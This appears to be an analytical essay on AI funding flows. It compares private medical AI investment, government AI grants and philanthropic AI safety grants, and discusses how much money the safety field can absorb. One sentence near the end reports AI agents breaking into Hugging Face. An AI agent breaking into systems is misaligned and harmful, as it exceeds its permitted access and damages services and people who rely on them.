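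The index's 2023 edition ranked medical and healthcare companies first for private AI investment in 2022, with $6.1 billion, just ahead of data management and cloud computing. That was still well under a tenth of the $113 billion raised by AI companies of every kind that year. Medicine's total has nearly doubled since, but investment in general AI has grown much faster, and medicine no longer ranks first. In 2025 the infrastructure and models category alone raised more than all AI companies did in 2022.

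These figures leave out what established companies spend from their own revenue, such as the $40 billion Google plans to invest in data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas by the end of 2027. They also stop at 2025. Rock Health's *H1 2026 funding and market overview* (2026) reports that American digital health start-ups raised $7.4 billion in the first half of 2026, $1 billion more than in the first half of 2025. Because Rock Health no longer labels companies as "AI-enabled", that total covers weight-loss services as well as Aidoc, a clinical AI company that raised $150 million for the second time in less than a year.

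### What governments pay for

Medicine receives a much larger share of government AI grants than of private AI investment. The US federal government awarded $5.05 billion in AI-related grants in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The Department of Health and Human Services supplied 41.6% of that, or about $2.1 billion, whereas medicine and pharmaceuticals together received 6.5% of private investment. The National Science Foundation supplied another $1.9 billion and was the largest funder until the health department's grants began to rise steeply in 2020. The Department of Energy, whose work includes climate modelling, supplied about $0.3 billion.

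Federal agencies also spent $810 million on AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, 74% of it by the Department of Defense. European figures are not comparable, because they leave out grants and often record the most a contract could cost rather than what a government paid. In 2024, health bodies accounted for about 14% of European contract spending on AI.

Public spending on safety is harder to add up. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute's pooled research fund, the Alignment Project, is worth more than £27 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so taxpayers supply only part of that money. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain is putting another £100 million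 into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to models rather than cash.

In the United States, two federal agencies run the AI Forge programme, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Nobody seems to publish a total for all countries' safety institutes. The British sums come to £227 million over several years, excluding the companies' credits, which is still far less than the American health department awards in AI grants in a single year.

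### Who pays to reduce the risk

Outside the AI companies, most of the money for reducing the risks of general AI comes from a few philanthropic funders. Manifund, a platform for making grants in public, tracks the main ones. The table gives its figures as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
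| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | $53 million |
| **Total** | **About $566 million** | **About $1.85 billion** |

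Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 72% of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so one couple probably paid for more than half of that year's safety grants. Safety funding therefore mostly reflects what a few rich people decided, and it is a poor measure of how much society as a whole cares.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in an interview that when Coefficient took up AI safety about ten years ago, it judged that a low probability of a very large outcome justified the attention (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). This judgment applies the standard of expected loss. Berger also thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but might never win a majority of voters.

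The 2026 column is partly guesswork. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. When Manifund checked, Coefficient's public grant lists showed only $287 million for 2026, but they leave out some of the largest grants, including $160 million for Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare.

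Manifund has also revised its estimates within a few months. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $20 million from Lightcone Commons. Longview's figure has since fallen to $200 million, while the other two have more than doubled.

The totals also count some money twice. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture. Even without the funders that have no recorded grants in 2025, safety funders expect to give about two and a half times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

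Other foundations concentrate on present harms. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) describes Humanity AI, through which ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, plan to spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. At $100 million a year, that is less than a fifth of what safety funders gave in 2025. None of the ten is among the main safety funders, and nothing suggests that Moskovitz and Tuna would have funded work on labour rights if they had never worried about extinction. The funding gap is therefore weak evidence for critics who fear that work on extinction risk gets money meant for present harms.

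### A hundred to one

PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a baseline of $0.22 billion for strictly defined philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2025. Investors put $22.3 billion into medical and pharmaceutical AI that year, about 100 times the safety baseline, and about 650 times the baseline into the infrastructure and models category.

The baseline looks low, since Coefficient says it alone committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. A strict definition might exclude much of that, however. With Manifund's figure of $566 million, the ratios fall to about 39 to 1 for medicine and pharmaceuticals and 250 to 1 for infrastructure and models.

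Neither set of ratios includes what AI companies spend on safety. Nobody outside the companies knows the total, but it could easily exceed all the grants. If the companies in the infrastructure and models category put 1% of the money they raised into safety, that would be $1.4 billion, two and a half times Manifund's total for 2025.

It is also unclear what should count as company spending on safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that OpenAI will provide $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, training and technical support for organisations such as water utilities. The subsidy may make attacks by a dangerous AI system less likely to succeed, but it also wins customers and may cost OpenAI well under $1 billion. OpenAI also said in August that it was slowing the development of its models while it overhauled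 its research and training systems. No table of funders would include a delay like that, even though it could cost a company more in lost sales than all the safety grants combined.

Investments and grants also differ in what the funder gets back. An investor who puts $10 million into a company that reads scans gets shares and hopes to sell them for more, betting on how much hospitals will eventually pay for the product. A funder who gives $10 million to a safety laboratory gets no money back. Safety research mostly benefits people who never pay for it, so it attracts little investment even if it is very valuable. The difference between medical investment and safety grants therefore mainly reflects the fact that medical AI has paying customers.

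Comparing grants with grants is fairer:

| Money for AI in medicine or biology | Amount | Safety grants in 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in medicine and pharmaceuticals, 2025 | $22.3 billion | $0.22 billion | 100 to 1 |
| The same | $22.3 billion | $0.57 billion | 39 to 1 |
| US health department's AI grants, 2024 | $2.1 billion | $0.57 billion | 3.7 to 1 |

Most of the 100-to-1 gap disappears when only grants are compared. The remaining ratio is rough because it compares grants from one government department in 2024 with grants from private donors worldwide in 2025, and it leaves out medical charities.

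CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push* describes a large biology project to measure how cells respond to changes and train AI models on the results. More than $500 million of the $1.8 billion is federal money that agencies had already spent on existing data. If the project spends the remaining $1.3 billion evenly over five years, it will cost about $260 million a year, less than half the total safety grants made in 2025.

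### The OpenAI Foundation's two causes

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds both medicine and AI safety. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor, restates a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", the foundation's name for preparing society for the problems that more capable AI will bring. The foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion over the first year in these two causes, as well as in jobs and community programmes.

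Funding for medicine has moved faster so far than funding for resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* dates the first $100 million of life-science grants to April 2026. That September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, including one meant to help predict how the body absorbs new drugs. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by November. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $50 million for community organisations, with a further $50 million to follow in 2026.

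The announced sums are about $225 million for life sciences and $130 million for resilience, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Only part of the resilience money is for the dangers of advanced general systems, because the programme also covers biosecurity, cyberattacks and AI's effects on children. If that part is a quarter of the $130 million, life sciences are getting about seven times as much.

This is a real trade-off, but it also shows that the three flows are hard to separate. Taylor hopes that AI's ability to reason across complex data will help researchers understand Alzheimer's, which sounds more like a use of general AI than of a narrow system. Many of the life-science grants will pay for laboratory measurements rather than AI.

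The foundation also has a conflict of interest, because its wealth depends on the value of the company whose products its safety grantees might criticise. The Next Web argues that the same problem will affect independent scrutiny of AI in general as donors who made their money from AI companies become more important. A fall in AI share prices would then cut the money for safety research along with the money for building AI. Some funders have tried to protect themselves. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default gives a malaria charity its shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in.

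### Could the field use more?

A field is neglected if more money for it would buy something worth having. A small share of the money, like a small share of papers, does not by itself show neglect.

Much more money may soon be available. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, which were worth $112 billion at the price of its November 2026 stock market listing, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could give away about $37 billion a year. Much of it will probably go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But if 5% went to AI safety, that would match the total Manifund expects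 safety funders to give in 2026.

PierreChuzeville's model estimates how much of this new money the field could use. It starts with the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then makes assumptions about when they can sell their shares, how fast they will give the money away and how much will go to strict AI safety. In its central case, the money available for safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of that responsibly. About $20 billion goes unused between 2028 and 2032 in this case, and from 2033 the field has grown enough to use all the money available.

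The $0.92 billion is an assumption about people and organisations, and it is hard to reconcile with Manifund's figures. Funders already expect to give twice as much in 2026 as the field could use well in 2028 according to the model. They may be about to waste a lot of money, they may be paying for work that falls outside the model's definition of strict safety, or the model's estimate may be too low. All three are probably partly true.

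People are likely to be scarcer than money. The 2025 grants came to roughly $500,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 full-time staff at organisations devoted to AI safety. If the number of staff stayed the same, the 2026 grants would come to $1.7 million per person. Some of that can pay for computing power, but the field will have to hire quickly to spend the rest well. In September 2026 Coefficient invited people to found new safety organisations and offered from $200,000 to more than $200 million to those it backs. The scale of that offer suggests that too few good organisations were already waiting for money.

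Some funders are also struggling to give money away. Kumar Garg, whose non-profit connects donors with scientific projects, told KSL that spending philanthropic money is hard. The head of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds admitted that the 2026 process had caused confusion and delays, and that some recommended projects had not received their grants. Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on two safety programmes by the summer of 2026 but had announced no recipients by November. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away $40 million with about one full-time employee.

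When funders have offered more money, they have usually found more projects they wanted to support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons planned a first round of $15–25 million and now expects to give about $45 million. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that good projects existed. Moskovitz joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round as a second donor, and evaluators may become less strict when they have more money to give.

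### What the next dollar would buy

More money for small projects would probably fund work that reviewers already think is good. In a 2026 round run by the initiative grantmaking.ai, 581 projects applied for a share of $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and the initiative funded 33, so it left at least 58 endorsed projects unfunded. Small projects may well be short of money, but they can't absorb billions. The average grant was about $30,000, so funding all 58 at that rate would cost less than $2 million, about a thousandth of what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026.

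Larger grants can build organisations that would not otherwise exist. Smith reports that Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025. The following July, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two key organisations to analyse the breach. Berger thinks that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Another safety organisation, FAR.AI, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 to expand its research, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

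Redwood is a good example of what earlier grants bought, but it does not show what the next $36 million would buy. A second organization like it might find problems the first had missed, or it might just hire the first one's staff. Berger says government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. If private laboratories are hiring them away, some of the new money is only moving experts between employers.

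Nobody has measured how much any of this lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so models like Jones's can't determine how much to spend. Medicine can use more money too. Mahajan and Trefethen write that there is far more valuable scientific data to collect than any one funder could pay for. Deciding whether the OpenAI Foundation should move its next $100 million from drug data to model safety would require an estimate of the benefit from each, and neither programme has published one.

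The best use of more safety money also depends on when dangerous systems might arrive. Training new researchers and founding laboratories may take years to produce results, but they are good investments if the danger is twenty years away. If it is only three years away, funders would do better to pay for computing power and extra staff at existing organisations, even if they get less for each dollar.
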